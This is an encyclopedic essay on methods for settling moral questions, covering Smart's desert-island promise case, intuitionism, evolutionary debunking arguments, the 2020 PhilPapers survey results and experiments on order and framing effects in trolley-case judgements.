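# Methods for settling moral questions: intuition, meta-rules and single ethical frameworks

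## What it takes to settle a moral question

A moral question is one about what someone ought to do, or what is good, that the non-moral facts alone do not answer. Examples include whether to break a promise in order to help a stranger and whether a society should enforce surrogate-motherhood contracts. An answer to a moral question is a verdict. A moral theory, or framework, is a set of principles meant to give verdicts over a range of cases. One example is utilitarianism, according to which the right act is the one that does most for everyone's well-being. Another is Immanuel Kant's duty-based ethics.

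Philosophers disagree about which moral theory is correct and about what, if anything, could make one correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* (2003) places a third subject between these two disputes: how a person facing a moral question can responsibly reach a decision from what she already believes. Methods for settling moral questions belong to this third subject, though they all soon involve the other two disputes.

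### A promise on a desert island

J. J. C. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, took up a case that philosophers were already discussing. A friend promises a man dying on a desert island that he will give the man's fortune to a jockey club. After his rescue, the friend decides that a hospital could do more good with the money. Nobody else knows about the promise. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, retold the story with more detail: the fortune is a hoard of gold, the club is the South Australian Jockey Club, and the Royal Adelaide Hospital badly needs a new X-ray machine.

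Smart, a utilitarian, thought the survivor should give the gold to the hospital, which could do more good with it. A utilitarian's usual reason for keeping a promise is that breaking it would weaken general trust in promises, but breaking this one would not, because it is secret. Smart acknowledged that breaking it would slightly weaken the survivor's own habit of keeping promises and force him to lie whenever someone asked what the dying man wanted. Smart was "pretty sure" that he himself would in practice keep the promise. He even thought that if a note in a bottle washed ashore and exposed the survivor, other people would be rational to condemn him for doing the most rational thing.

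More information might not settle the matter, as Smart explained in 1973. A philosopher like W. D. Ross, who counted promise-keeping among several basic duties, could agree with Smart that the hospital option has the better total consequences and still hold that choosing it would be unjust, because the survivor promised otherwise. They would disagree about what to do even though they agreed on the facts about the X-ray machine, the patients and the secrecy, and on the value judgment about which outcome is better.

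Many moral disputes, unlike this one, are partly about facts. Smart thought that tyrants who commit atrocities for the sake of a future utopia make a factual mistake, since nobody can predict the distant future well enough to know that the benefits will outweigh the misery. A better grasp of the facts would end that dispute, at least with a tyrant who cared about the answer. The island case is useful because it leaves few facts to dispute.

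People also don't seem to simply observe the missing piece. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* puts it, we do not appear to perceive moral truth as we perceive a computer screen in front of us, or to understand it as we understand that all roosters are male. Some philosophers hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact, open in principle to ordinary inquiry. But they must explain which natural facts those are, and a full record of events on the island would not provide that explanation.

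### What a method does

Henry Sidgwick's *Methods of Ethics* defines a method of ethics as "any rational procedure by which we determine what individual human beings" ought to do. We can describe any such procedure by its inputs, what it does with them, and its output. Every serious method takes in the facts of the case, but because the facts are not enough, it also needs another input. The main families of method differ mainly in what that other input is.

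Intuitive methods use a moral intuition as the verdict, perhaps after some checking. An intuition here is a moral judgement, or a sense that a moral claim is true, that the person does not infer from other beliefs. Methods that rely on meta-rules start with candidate moral rules and reject those that fail a rule about rules, such as a requirement that they be universal or simple. Voting methods give weight to each of several moral rules or whole theories and choose the option with the most support. Single-framework methods derive every verdict from one source. In preference utilitarianism, that source is the preferences of everyone affected, counted equally. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, it is what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better, where those wants agree.

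On the island, a survivor who relies on intuition asks whether breaking the promise seems wrong to him. Another might ask whether he could accept a rule that lets everyone break a secret promise to the dead when the money would do more good elsewhere. A third weighs his promise against the benefit to the patients, and a fourth works out what his single theory implies. The answer need not be a single act, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) points out, some theories identify only which acts are wrong and so may leave several permissible.

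The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral reasoning gives two reasons to doubt that we can settle a moral question just by finding the correct moral theory, getting the facts right and deducing the answer. First, moral theories grow out of people's convictions about what matters, and a theory can fail if it has implications that those people cannot accept on reflection. Its standing therefore depends partly on the results of applying it. Second, a theory that does justice to the complexity of moral life will contain elements that conflict with each other in more ways than any list of priorities could foresee. The first reason applies even to a theory like Smart's, but the second has less force against it because it has only one principle.

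### Criterion and decision procedure

A criterion of rightness is whatever makes an act right, whether or not anyone can use it when deciding. A decision procedure is the series of steps an agent follows to reach a verdict. People easily confuse the two, as they do in many quick objections to moral theories.

In Smart's example, a man sees someone drowning in a river near Berchtesgaden in 1938, dives in without time to think, and pulls out Adolf Hitler. By the utilitarian criterion the rescue was wrong, because leaving Hitler to drown would have had better results. But a utilitarian can still recommend diving in without calculation, since it almost always leads to the right act, and can praise the rescuer, since the world needs people with that disposition. Besides lack of time, bias gives a utilitarian reason to rely on ordinary rules. In Smart's 1973 essay, a man who has informally promised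 to take the worse paid of two jobs may easily talk himself into overestimating the good he could do in the other.

Contemporary act consequentialists, who hold that an act is right when no available alternative has better consequences, mostly accept this separation between what makes an act right and how to decide what to do. According to SMU's *Kinds of Ethical Theories*, they generally advise people to follow rules set in advance, because calculating afresh each time tends to be counterproductive. G. E. Moore went further and argued that one should never think as a utilitarian in a concrete case, which Smart considered an exaggeration. Some subjective consequentialists reject the separation. They hold that the right act is to try to maximize the good, whether or not one succeeds, so following the procedure is what makes the act right.

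Smart used an example about sailors to show what a person should do when she knows that criterion and procedure give different answers. In the example, a nautical almanac gives the correct position in 99% of cases, and a long direct calculation gives it in all of them. A sailor without time for the calculation should use the almanac. But a sailor who has done the calculation and trusts it should not still steer by the almanac. Smart called the moral equivalent of doing so "rule-worship". He acknowledged that the argument depends on the sailor being right to trust his arithmetic. If errors are likely enough, the almanac may be the better choice.

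Neither of the usual reasons for following a rule of thumb applies to the survivor of the island. Nothing in the story hurries him, and he keeps none of the gold himself. Smart therefore could not fall back on the rule of thumb, and did not try to. But he did think that utilitarians have good reason to make promise-keeping a habit, and a man with that habit may well send the gold to the jockey club. Under the same theory, then, an act can be wrong even though the character that produced it is good. This may be a sensible division or a sign that something has gone wrong, but it does mean that showing a theory to be a poor guide in the moment is not enough to show that it is false.

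### Standards for judging a method

One obvious requirement is that a method give a verdict whenever someone needs one. A short list of rules will often fail to do this. If the survivor's list contains "keep your promises" and "help the sick when you can", it doesn't tell him which to follow when they conflict. The rule-utilitarians whom Smart attacked judged acts by rules and rules by their consequences. Where two rules clashed, or no rule applied, they judged the individual act by its consequences. But a method that always picks a winner can be falsely precise, because two options may be equally good, or nobody may be able to tell which is better. Smart allowed that in such cases one might sometimes have to toss a penny.

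The verdicts should also be consistent with each other. The standard illustration is a pair of cases from Judith Jarvis Thomson. In one, the driver of a runaway trolley can turn it away from five people and onto one. In the other, a surgeon can kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five patients. Most people think the driver may turn the trolley but the surgeon may not kill the man. These verdicts do not contradict each other, but anyone who holds both is committed to some morally relevant difference between the cases, and such a difference has proved hard to find.

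The philosopher Holly Smith describes a further requirement, the "Useability Demand", that people must be able to use an acceptable moral principle to guide their moral decisions. Critics argue that theories fail this demand if they make rightness depend on actual consequences, since nobody knows those in advance. Defenders reply that people need not be able to apply a theory's criterion of rightness directly, so long as it lets us evaluate the procedures they do use. In 1973 Smart conceded the deeper difficulty that utilitarianism will lack a secure theoretical basis until someone finds a way to assign objective probabilities to future events. He added that Ross's theory was no better off, because any theory that gives weight to doing good needs those probabilities too, and Ross's also needed a way to weigh one duty against another.

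A method could meet all of these demands and still be worthless. For example, a rule could give a disputed sum to whichever claimant comes first in the alphabet. This rule yields a verdict in nearly every case, never contradicts itself, and is easy to apply. It awards the gold to the Royal Adelaide Hospital. Nobody would think that this had settled the question, because alphabetical order has nothing to do with what matters in the case. A method must therefore also track something that matters. This is by far the hardest standard to apply, since philosophers do not agree about what there is to track.

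### Finding an answer or making up one's mind

A moral realist holds that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them. For the realist, a method is a way of finding an answer that already exists, and a good method is a reliable one. Moral intuitions can then serve as clues to an independent truth, much as observations do in science. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called this the "natural model" and contrasted it with a "constructive model", in which people build a theory partly from their intuitions. An anti-realist denies that there are independent moral truths. For her, a method is a way of making up her mind, and a good one leaves her with commitments that fit together and that she can stand by when she fully understands them.

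Smart's argument shows the difference. In 1973 he assumed non-cognitivism, a version of anti-realism on which "ought" mainly expresses approval rather than stating a fact, so he could not claim to have proved that the survivor should give the gold to the hospital. He appealed instead to his readers' benevolence, and asked whether anyone could deny that the survivor had acted rightly without being open to a charge of heartlessness. Smart saw that Ross could reply that if we can see that we have a duty to keep promises, the fact that this duty sometimes conflicts with human happiness may be sad, but it is no argument against it.

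Even if anti-realism is true, some verdicts are better than others, because attitudes can clash. As Smart observed, "Boo to snakes" is inconsistent with "Hurrah for reptiles". But anti-realism does change how much authority judgements about particular cases have. In science, observations are usually more secure than the theories they test. If moral judgements express feelings, Smart asked, why should a feeling about one promise count for more than a feeling about happiness in general? He was inclined to let the general principle correct the particular feeling, though he admitted to "some tendency to feel the opposite". A person can use most of the methods without first deciding between realism and anti-realism, but judging how well a method works is much harder without leaning towards one of them.

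### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers 2023) reports the results of the 2020 PhilPapers survey, which is the best evidence of what professional philosophers think about these matters. No newer survey of the same kind appears to have replaced it. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 (23%) completed it. On the main question about moral theory, respondents could endorse one or more of consequentialism, on which rightness depends on consequences; deontology, on which duties matter in their own right; and virtue ethics, which starts from what a virtuous person would do.

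| Theory | Accept or lean towards it | Accept or lean towards it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue ethics | 37.0% | 25.0% |
| Deontology | 32.1% | 19.7% |
| Consequentialism | 30.6% | 21.4% |

No theory comes close to a majority, and the order of the last two depends on the counting method. About 15% gave a combined answer, and another 31 respondents wrote in "pluralism" as an alternative. Respondents agree more about the status of moral claims, with 62.1% accepting or leaning towards moral realism and 26.1% towards anti-realism. Just under a thousand respondents answered whether morality rests on general principles at all, with 54.6% favouring the view that it does and 33.7% the view that it does not.

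These figures need some care because the sample leans heavily towards English-language, analytic philosophy, and those who replied may differ from those who did not. Bourget and Chalmers do not offer the results as a guide to the truth, since they think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on it. Philosophers who answered in both 2009 and 2020 mostly kept their views, with most shifts under two percentage points.

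The survey also asked which philosophical methods are the most useful or important. Of the respondents, 49.5% supported intuition-based philosophy and 29.0% rejected it.

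## Relying on moral intuition

In everyday speech an intuition is a hunch or gut feeling, but philosophers who rely on intuition mean something narrower. The word causes enough trouble that one intuitionist, who reviewed a book on the subject by another, Michael Huemer, for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, prefers not to use it.

### What counts as an intuition

In *Moral Intuition, Moral Theory, and Practical Ethics*, Jeff McMahan uses "moral intuition" only for spontaneous judgements, meaning those not inferred from other beliefs. For example, when he considers torturing a cat, he judges it wrong without consulting anything else he believes. A spontaneous judgement can still take a long time to form, because a person may have to study a complicated case before she has taken in its features, much as she might study a complicated work of art before knowing whether she likes it.

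In *Moral Knowledge*, a chapter of his book *Ethical Intuitionism*, Huemer (2005) treats an intuition as an appearance instead of a judgement, meaning that something seems true to a person when she thinks about it, before she has reasoned about it. An appearance can persist even when she no longer believes it. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer after she has measured both. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that a surgeon should kill one patient to save five and admit that it still seems wrong. That appearance is an intuition under Huemer's definition but not under McMahan's, though in most cases the two definitions pick out the same thing.

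Many firm moral opinions are not intuitions under either definition. The belief that the United States should not have invaded Iraq in 2003 rests on further beliefs about deaths and weapons, so it is not an intuition, though it probably depends partly on an intuition about killing. The same belief can also be an intuition for one person and an inference for another. One person may find it immediately compelling that killing adults is generally wrong, while another generalizes from many particular killings that struck him as wrong.

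Intuitions also differ from emotions, since an intuition presents a claim as true and an emotion, on Huemer's view, does not. Richard Price drew a similar distinction in the eighteenth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intuitionism in Ethics*, he took intuition to be a use of the understanding and contrasted it with the "moral sense" of the sentimentalists. People can find it harder to tell the two apart in their own minds. Sidgwick warned that any strong sentiment tends to turn into "the semblance of an intuition", and that hearing an opinion often enough can make it look self-evident. He observed that people see what is polite as quickly and clearly as they see what is right, although politeness rests only on custom.

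A considered judgement, unlike an intuition, is defined by the condition of the person making it, who must be informed and calm and have nothing to gain. She may reach it through a long argument, and she can also have intuitions while furious. If the survivor of the desert island calmly feels bound to send the gold to the jockey club, and this does not rest on other beliefs, he has an intuition that is also a considered judgement. If he feels bound only because he believes his friends would otherwise despise him, it is not an intuition.

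### Whether cases or principles should yield

Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, sorts intuitions by how general they are, and argues that different kinds go wrong in different ways.

| Kind of intuition | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | One should turn the runaway trolley away from the five and towards the one | Bias from emotion, culture and evolution |
| Mid-level | Other things being equal, one ought to keep one's promises | The same biases, and overgeneralization |
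| Abstract | The right act is always the one with the best consequences | Overgeneralization |
| Formal | "Better than" is transitive: if A beats B, and B beats C, then A beats C | Gives no verdict without other premises |

People overgeneralize when they accept a general claim because it fits the cases that come easily to mind. Huemer's example is the claim that if one event caused another, the second would not have happened without the first. This sounds right until one imagines two assassins firing at the same man. The first bullet to arrive kills him, but the other would have killed him anyway.

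McMahan starts from particular cases. He accepts that physics rightly overrides common sense about matter, and says it has this authority because of its predictions and the control it gives us over nature. No moral theory has a comparable record, and philosophers do not even agree on what would count in a theory's favour. So a person has little reason to give up a compelling intuition when a theory conflicts with it. McMahan adds that philosophers do not treat moral theories as having such authority. For example, R. M. Hare's version of the Golden Rule implied that remaining childless is wrong, other things being equal. Readers asked directly whether it matters that a child would later have been glad to exist, instead of going back to Hare's earlier books to check the foundations.

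Howard Nye, in *The Palgrave Handbook of Philosophical Methods* (2015), gives directly plausible principles priority over intuitions about cases. He calls a principle directly plausible if it seems true when considered by itself, apart from what it implies. Nye holds that cases can suggest principles and help clarify what they mean, but that conflict with an intuition about a case is never in itself a reason to reject a principle.

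Nye asks us to imagine an English aristocrat who beats his peasants for trivial reasons and sees nothing wrong with it. He finds it plausible that the reasons against beating a man are weaker if the man isn't a gentleman. Then someone makes him spell out that being a gentleman means having certain parents, education and manners. He now finds it more plausible that the strength of the reasons against hurting someone depends on how much it hurts them. But the old principle fits far more of his intuitions about particular cases. If a better fit with those intuitions can make up for a principle being less plausible, he can keep the old principle and go on beating his peasants without thinking it wrong.

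This is a good argument against anyone who treats intuitions about cases as fixed data, but McMahan does not. He would have the aristocrat first discard any intuitions that came from prejudice or self-interest. He also thinks that deeper principles justify our judgements about cases, although we have to discover those principles through the cases. He and Nye actually disagree about what to do when a principle that survives clarification conflicts with an intuition that has no obvious source of distortion.

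Nye's answer depends on distinguishing cases that clarify a principle from cases that merely conflict with it, and this distinction is hard to apply. To test the principle that nobody has to do more good just because others are not doing their share, Nye imagines two drowning children and two bystanders. One bystander walks away. The other has saved one child and could save the second by sacrificing a jacket. Nye thinks this case shows how petty the principle is, and so makes it less plausible in itself. Most people think it permissible not to send $200 to aid organizations, but Nye holds that this intuition does not weaken the principle that one must prevent serious harm when doing so takes only a trivial sacrifice. Perhaps he is right about both, but a reader who reacts differently has no independent way to tell the two kinds of case apart. Most moral philosophers revise their principles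 and their judgments about cases in light of each other, a method John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In practice, Nye seems closer to them than his official view suggests.

### Sidgwick's four conditions

Sidgwick wanted to know when a proposition that appears self-evident deserves the highest certainty we can attain. He set four conditions:

1. The terms of the proposition are clear and precise.
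2. Its self-evidence survives careful reflection.
3. It is consistent with the other propositions one accepts as self-evident.
4. Nobody denies it whom one has no more reason to suspect of error than oneself.

The fourth condition follows from the idea that truth is the same for all minds. If two people contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and a person with no reason to think the error is the other's must remain neutral for the time being.

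The ordinary rules of morality do badly on this test. Nearly everyone accepts "keep your promises" as long as it stays vague, but once it is precise enough to satisfy the first condition, people disagree about it and it fails the fourth. Suppose circumstances have changed so much that keeping a promise will have quite different effects from those foreseen. Sidgwick thought nearly everyone would agree that the person who received the promise ought to release the one who made it. If the recipient refuses, some people think the promise is still binding and others think it isn't. One can add qualifications to cover every such case, but the rule then becomes too complicated to look self-evident. Sidgwick looked instead to much more abstract principles, which led him towards utilitarianism.

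An intuition that fails the test can still have value. Sidgwick was describing the highest certainty available, and he asked only that an argument's premises come close to it. A person deciding what to do with a hoard of gold may have to act with less certainty than that.

### Huemer's argument

Huemer asks only for justification that later evidence could defeat. His argument runs roughly as follows:

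1. If something seems true to a person, she is justified in believing it unless she has grounds for doubt.
2. Some moral claims seem true, for example that enjoyment is better than suffering, or that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime he did not commit.
3. For some of these claims, nobody has grounds for doubt strong enough to defeat them.
4. So people are justified in believing some moral claims.

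Without the third step, the argument shows only that moral beliefs start with some credit, which they might then lose.

Huemer calls the first premise Phenomenal Conservatism. He argues that anyone who rejects it undermines their own position, because every argument relies on premises that seem true and seem to support a conclusion. Some critics reply that we should not trust moral intuition until we have independent evidence that it is reliable. But if we made the same demand of sight, memory and reasoning, we could never meet it, since any evidence we offered would come from one of them. Critics also cannot easily restrict the demand to intuition, because we know that nothing can be entirely red and entirely green at once, and we did not learn this by inspecting many objects.

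Huemer's argument shows that we must rely on some appearances, but not that every kind deserves equal trust. We can explain how light from a table reaches the eye, whereas Huemer himself describes the explanation of intuition's reliability as more controversial. Intuition therefore deserves some initial trust, but probably less than sight.

In the surgeon case, even philosophers whose theory requires the killing admit that it seems wrong to them. This is Huemer's best evidence against one possible objection to the second premise, namely that moral claims seem true only to people who already believe them.

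### Disagreement

Almost everyone in contemporary Western societies finds slavery and infanticide clearly wrong, but many societies have practised both. Huemer also cites a count in which 1,045 societies had at least occasional polygamy and 186 were exclusively monogamous. If people's intuitions depend so heavily on where they were born, they seem to have grounds for doubting those intuitions, which threatens the third step of the argument.

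Huemer accepts part of the objection. He would discount any intuition that is peculiar to one culture or not widely shared, and he expects this to rule out almost all of conventional sexual morality. People's practices are also only indirect evidence of what seems true to them. McMahan thinks that philosophers exaggerate the disagreement. His students come from very different cultures, yet virtually all of them say that it is permissible to turn the trolley but not to cut up the healthy patient. They tend to disagree more as the discussion moves from cases to theory.

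McMahan calls this evidence anecdotal, and students who choose a course in ethics are a narrow sample. If he is right, though, disagreement undermines abstract intuitions more than concrete ones, which is a problem for Huemer, who trusts some abstract intuitions more. Either way, the reply defends only widely shared intuitions, and there is often no such intuition about a disputed moral question.

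### Evolution

The evolutionary debunking argument applies even to intuitions on which people agree. Most people think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that human interests count for vastly more than those of animals. Natural selection would have favoured people who thought so, whether or not they were right.

Huemer explains why evolution seems to give us reason to distrust our values but not our eyes. An animal with accurate beliefs about where predators are will tend to live longer, so selection favours accuracy. But an animal that treats its own reproduction as good will leave more descendants whether or not reproduction really is good. If there are objective moral truths, our evolved values would match them only by luck.

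Sharon Street argued in 2006, in a passage that Huemer quotes, that we could not correct the errors by reflection. When we reflect on one value judgement, we test it against others, so if all our value judgements were contaminated at the start, we are testing it against contaminated judgements.

Huemer replies with an analogy. A detective separately asks six witnesses for the number plate of a getaway car. Two give the same number and the other four each give a different one. Most of the witnesses are wrong, but the detective can still be confident in the number that two of them gave, since the chance that two would guess the same wrong number is about one in 145 million. Intuitions that fit together might likewise be trustworthy even if most intuitions are false.

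Agreement among moral intuitions, like agreement among witnesses' accounts, supports a conclusion only if each was reached independently. If one evolutionary process shaped all our intuitions, many of them could agree and still be wrong.

Huemer's second reply, which does not need independent witnesses, is that a bias pushes in a particular direction. Evolution would favour approval of whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, and self-interest would favour whatever benefits oneself. An intuition that does neither is unlikely to be a product of either bias. Evidence of a bias also does not show that an intuition is false. Someone who learns that evolution explains her intuition that incest is wrong has a reason not to rely on it, but she has not learned that incest is permissible.

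Peter Singer uses the debunking argument selectively. In 1974 he suggested that we assume our particular moral judgements derive from discarded religions, warped views of sex and customs that once helped groups to survive, and that we set them aside. In later work he has argued that evolution discredits intuitions that were useful to our ancestors but not those that arose as by-products. Nye objects that a by-product of evolution has no better connection to an independent moral truth than an adaptation does, so the argument discredits either all moral judgements or none. Evolution probably explains why we think pain is a reason not to hit ourselves with hammers, but that is no reason to stop thinking so. Nye accepts a weaker conclusion, that an intuition is less likely to come from an unspoken grasp of a defensible principle if it was adaptive, so we should check whether such a principle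 supports it.

Street's argument remains a serious problem for moral realists. Huemer can screen out the intuitions that evolution most obviously favoured, but he must still assume that the rest have some connection to the truth. An anti-realist needs no such connection, and Street herself concluded that values depend on our attitudes. Huemer objects that if no moral truth exists apart from our attitudes, we cannot dismiss a deep and widespread attitude as a bias that leads us away from moral truth.

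### Unfamiliar cases

Even if intuition is reliable, it cannot settle a moral question for someone who has no intuition about it. McMahan admits that our intuitions about many moral problems are weak, conflicting or absent. Sidgwick made a similar complaint about ordinary moral rules, which give no "clear and unhesitating decisions" on questions such as how far an advocate may say false things in court. This objection does not refute Huemer's argument, which concludes only that some moral beliefs are justified, but it is a more serious problem for intuition as a method of settling moral questions.

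Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain why people lack intuitions about some cases. Hardly anyone has had to choose where to send a runaway trolley, yet McMahan reports that his students respond strongly to the case, although they cannot explain why. Where an intuition is missing, he recommends working from related cases about which people have confident intuitions. Someone unsure about abortion might start from the conviction that killing an adult human being is far worse than killing a lizard, then ask what feature explains the difference and whether a fetus has it.

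This is sensible advice, but following it takes more than intuition, because she needs some view about which features carry over from one case to another. That view is at least the beginning of a principle. In some areas the procedure may never produce an answer. McMahan, for example, suspects that our convictions about bringing new people into existence conflict so deeply that no consistent position can preserve everything that is true in them.

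### Judgement without rules

Jonathan Dancy denies that moral judgement needs principles. According to his particularism, as Nye presents it, we cannot derive the moral facts from claims about which features count for or against an act in every context. For instance, pleasure usually counts in favour of an act, but a particularist may deny that a sadist's pleasure in his victim's pain does. A person improves her judgement by considering many similar cases, but particularists think she need not arrive at a rule.

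Nye agrees that considering more cases helps, but doubts that it helps enough. A racist slaveholder could consider a hundred cases, let race influence his judgement in every one, and believe he was being discerning. A general question could make him doubt himself: why should skin colour, hair texture and ancestry matter in themselves? Dancy's view can let him ask whether they matter in the case of a particular slave. Nye replies that they do not matter in that case because they do not matter in general, and a slaveholder with no sympathy for the slave may be able to see only the general point.

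Other opponents of moral theory say the slaveholder should defer to people with practical wisdom. But he and an abolitionist will disagree about who is wise, for much the same reasons they disagree about slavery.

Nye criticizes particularism, but his examples do not refute Dancy's claim about exceptionless rules. Many ethical principles hold only when other things are equal, and philosophers sympathetic to Dancy, such as Margaret Little and Mark Lance, have argued that Dancy's argument leaves room for such principles. A particularist who accepts them has an answer to the slaveholder, but one who rejects even these can do little more than advise him to look again.

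### Intuition on the island

Suppose that giving the gold to the hospital seems wrong to the survivor. According to Huemer's account, he is justified in believing it is wrong unless he finds grounds for doubt. Self-interest gives him no such grounds, since he gains nothing either way. But he was fond of the dying man, so emotion may be affecting his judgement. If he also finds it obvious that sick people matter more than a jockey club, he has to decide which of the two intuitions seems clearer.

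The exception for changed circumstances will not help him much, because his opinion about the best use of the money may be the only thing in the story that has changed since he made the promise. He also can't be released from the promise, because the man who could have released him is dead.

He could follow McMahan and vary the case, imagining first that his friend had asked him to sink the gold at sea, and then that the friend had asked him to give it to the friend's daughter. If the first promise seems hardly binding and the second strongly binding, his intuition may depend on the good the gold would do as well as on the promise. Nye would ask him to state the principle behind his intuition and consider it by itself. Perhaps the principle is that a promise binds just as strongly even if it was made in secret and the person who received it has died. Some people will find this plausible in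 itself, even after thinking about what it means. Others will wonder how a promise can matter so much when nobody is left to be disappointed.

If the first group is right, the survivor has a reason to send the gold to the jockey club, but he still does not know how many patients would outweigh that reason. If a second survivor had heard the same promise and felt just as sure that the hospital should have the gold, then under Sidgwick's fourth condition, both men would have to stay neutral until one found a reason to suspect the other's judgement or his own.

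## What experiments show about moral intuitions

Huemer argues that a person may trust an intuition until she finds grounds for doubting it. Psychologists have looked for such grounds by changing a detail of a case, or the way they present it, and checking whether people's judgements change. Many of these experiments use stories about runaway trolleys, so their results are easy to compare, but it is unclear how far they apply to judgements about promises or abortion.

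### The switch and the footbridge

In the switch case, a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, he can save the five only by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Both acts kill one person and save five, but most people accept throwing the switch and reject pushing the man.

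Philosophers often explain the difference by the doctrine of double effect, which holds that harming someone as a means to a good result is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. Pushing the man off the bridge uses him to stop the trolley, whereas the death of the person on the side track is a side effect of diverting it.

Physical contact also seems to matter. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, asked 1,418 people with graduate degrees, 497 of them in philosophy, to rate such acts from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). On average, they rated pushing the man 5.3, dropping a man through a trapdoor by pulling a lever 4.5, and throwing the switch 3.7. The push and the trapdoor both use a man's death as a means, so the doctrine of double effect cannot explain why people rated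 the push worse than the trapdoor.

The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene and his colleagues reported in 2009 that contact and intention both affect these judgements. Bago, Kovacs and colleagues repeated the test across 45 countries in *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022). They found that the use of personal force affected judgements in every cultural cluster they studied. In Western countries its effect also depended on intention, but elsewhere the evidence for this was inconclusive and varied with which participants they excluded. They found no strong link between these effects and how individualist or collectivist people were. Huemer would discount an intuition found in only one culture. The aversion to using personal force does not appear to be limited in this way, though it could still be a bias that everyone shares.

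Greene explains the footbridge verdict by a conflict between two kinds of mental process. Fast, automatic, emotional processes make people recoil from pushing a man to his death, while slow deliberation tells them that five deaths are worse than one. *Moral Dilemmas*, by Demaree-Cotton and Kahane, describes the stories that Greene's group used to test this "dual-process" account. In a hard case, villagers are hiding from enemy soldiers when a baby starts to cry, and the mother must either smother it or let the soldiers find and kill them all. In an easy case, a new mother considers killing her baby only because she does not want it. Hard cases activated brain areas associated with conflict and cognitive control. In another experiment, Greene's group gave people a second mental task while they judged. This slowed judgements in favour of the sacrifice but not judgements against it, as expected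 if only judgements in favour depend on deliberation.

Some critics dispute the interpretation of the brain scans. Demaree-Cotton and Kahane worry instead that researchers designed these stories to set a repellent act against a better outcome, so the design itself may produce the conflict between emotion and reason. They mention a hospital director who has one liver for two dying boys. His choice is agonizing, but it is hard to believe that his emotions favour one boy and his reason the other. Greene's account may therefore hold for the footbridge case but not for moral conflict in general.

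### Order and wording

People who consider the footbridge case first tend to say that pushing the man is bad and that throwing the switch is about as bad. People who consider the switch case first tend to approve of throwing the switch but not of pushing the man. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found order effects of similar size among professional philosophers and two comparison groups.

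In 2015 they tried to remove the effect. They told half of the participants to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases influenced them just as much. The table gives average ratings for all participants, with higher numbers meaning morally worse. The last column gives the difference in standard deviations.

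| Act | Rating when first | Rating when second | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |
| Dropping him through a trapdoor | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |

Philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or who said they already had a stable opinion, did no better than the rest. Among professors specializing in ethics, 26% gave both of their trolley cases the same rating when the switch case came first, and 56% did so when it came second. With only 99 such professors, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit of expertise. Philosophers as a whole showed slightly smaller order effects in these comparisons, though this could well be chance. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later studies have confirmed the main findings.

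*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) argues that the order of cases changes judgements only about acts that people normally find acceptable, and only when an unacceptable act comes immediately before. This makes order effects harder to use in support of utilitarianism. Order barely changes the judgement that pushing the man is wrong, which utilitarians want to overturn. It mainly weakens the judgement that using the switch is permissible, which utilitarians share with most other people.

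Wording can have an even larger effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman used a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. A disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. One programme will save 200 for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Among philosophers, 32% chose the gamble when the first problem they read described the outcomes as people saved, and 79% chose it when that problem described the same outcomes as people dying. The figures for other academics were 43% and 83%.

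Schwitzgebel and Cushman argue against the explanation that participants may have understood the two descriptions differently. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 people will die" means at least 600, it makes sense to prefer the certain option under the first description and the gamble under the second. They say this reading should have produced the same pattern in the second problem each person saw, since the wording was the same. Instead, the answers there moved towards those given under the opposite wording. They also expected experts on framing to know that the numbers were exact, but the experts did no better.

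### How many judgements survive

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concludes from such studies that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify belief without support from other beliefs. In *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, Demaree-Cotton (2014) objects that Sinnott-Armstrong never estimates how often order or wording changes a person's moral judgment.

Demaree-Cotton proposes a way to estimate how often the order of cases changes people's moral judgements. In an experiment by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a likely defect. Participants read versions in which the buyer was a stranger, an acquaintance or a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% judged it worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger, but only 66% did when the friend came first. From this 22-point difference, she estimates that order decided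 the answer for 22% of people and that the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order. Across the statistically significant effects she collected, an average of about 80% of judgements would have stayed the same. She suggests that this is reliable enough for a belief to have some initial justification. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of an unjustified belief has a 45% chance of being false.

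Demaree-Cotton's 80% probably overestimates stability, because the difference between two groups measures only the net change. If 30 people in every 100 would change their answer in one direction and 10 in the other, the groups would differ by only 20 points even though 40 people would change their answer. She assumes that nobody moves against the trend. The only way to check this is to give the same people both versions, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) did for four types of framing effect in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements.

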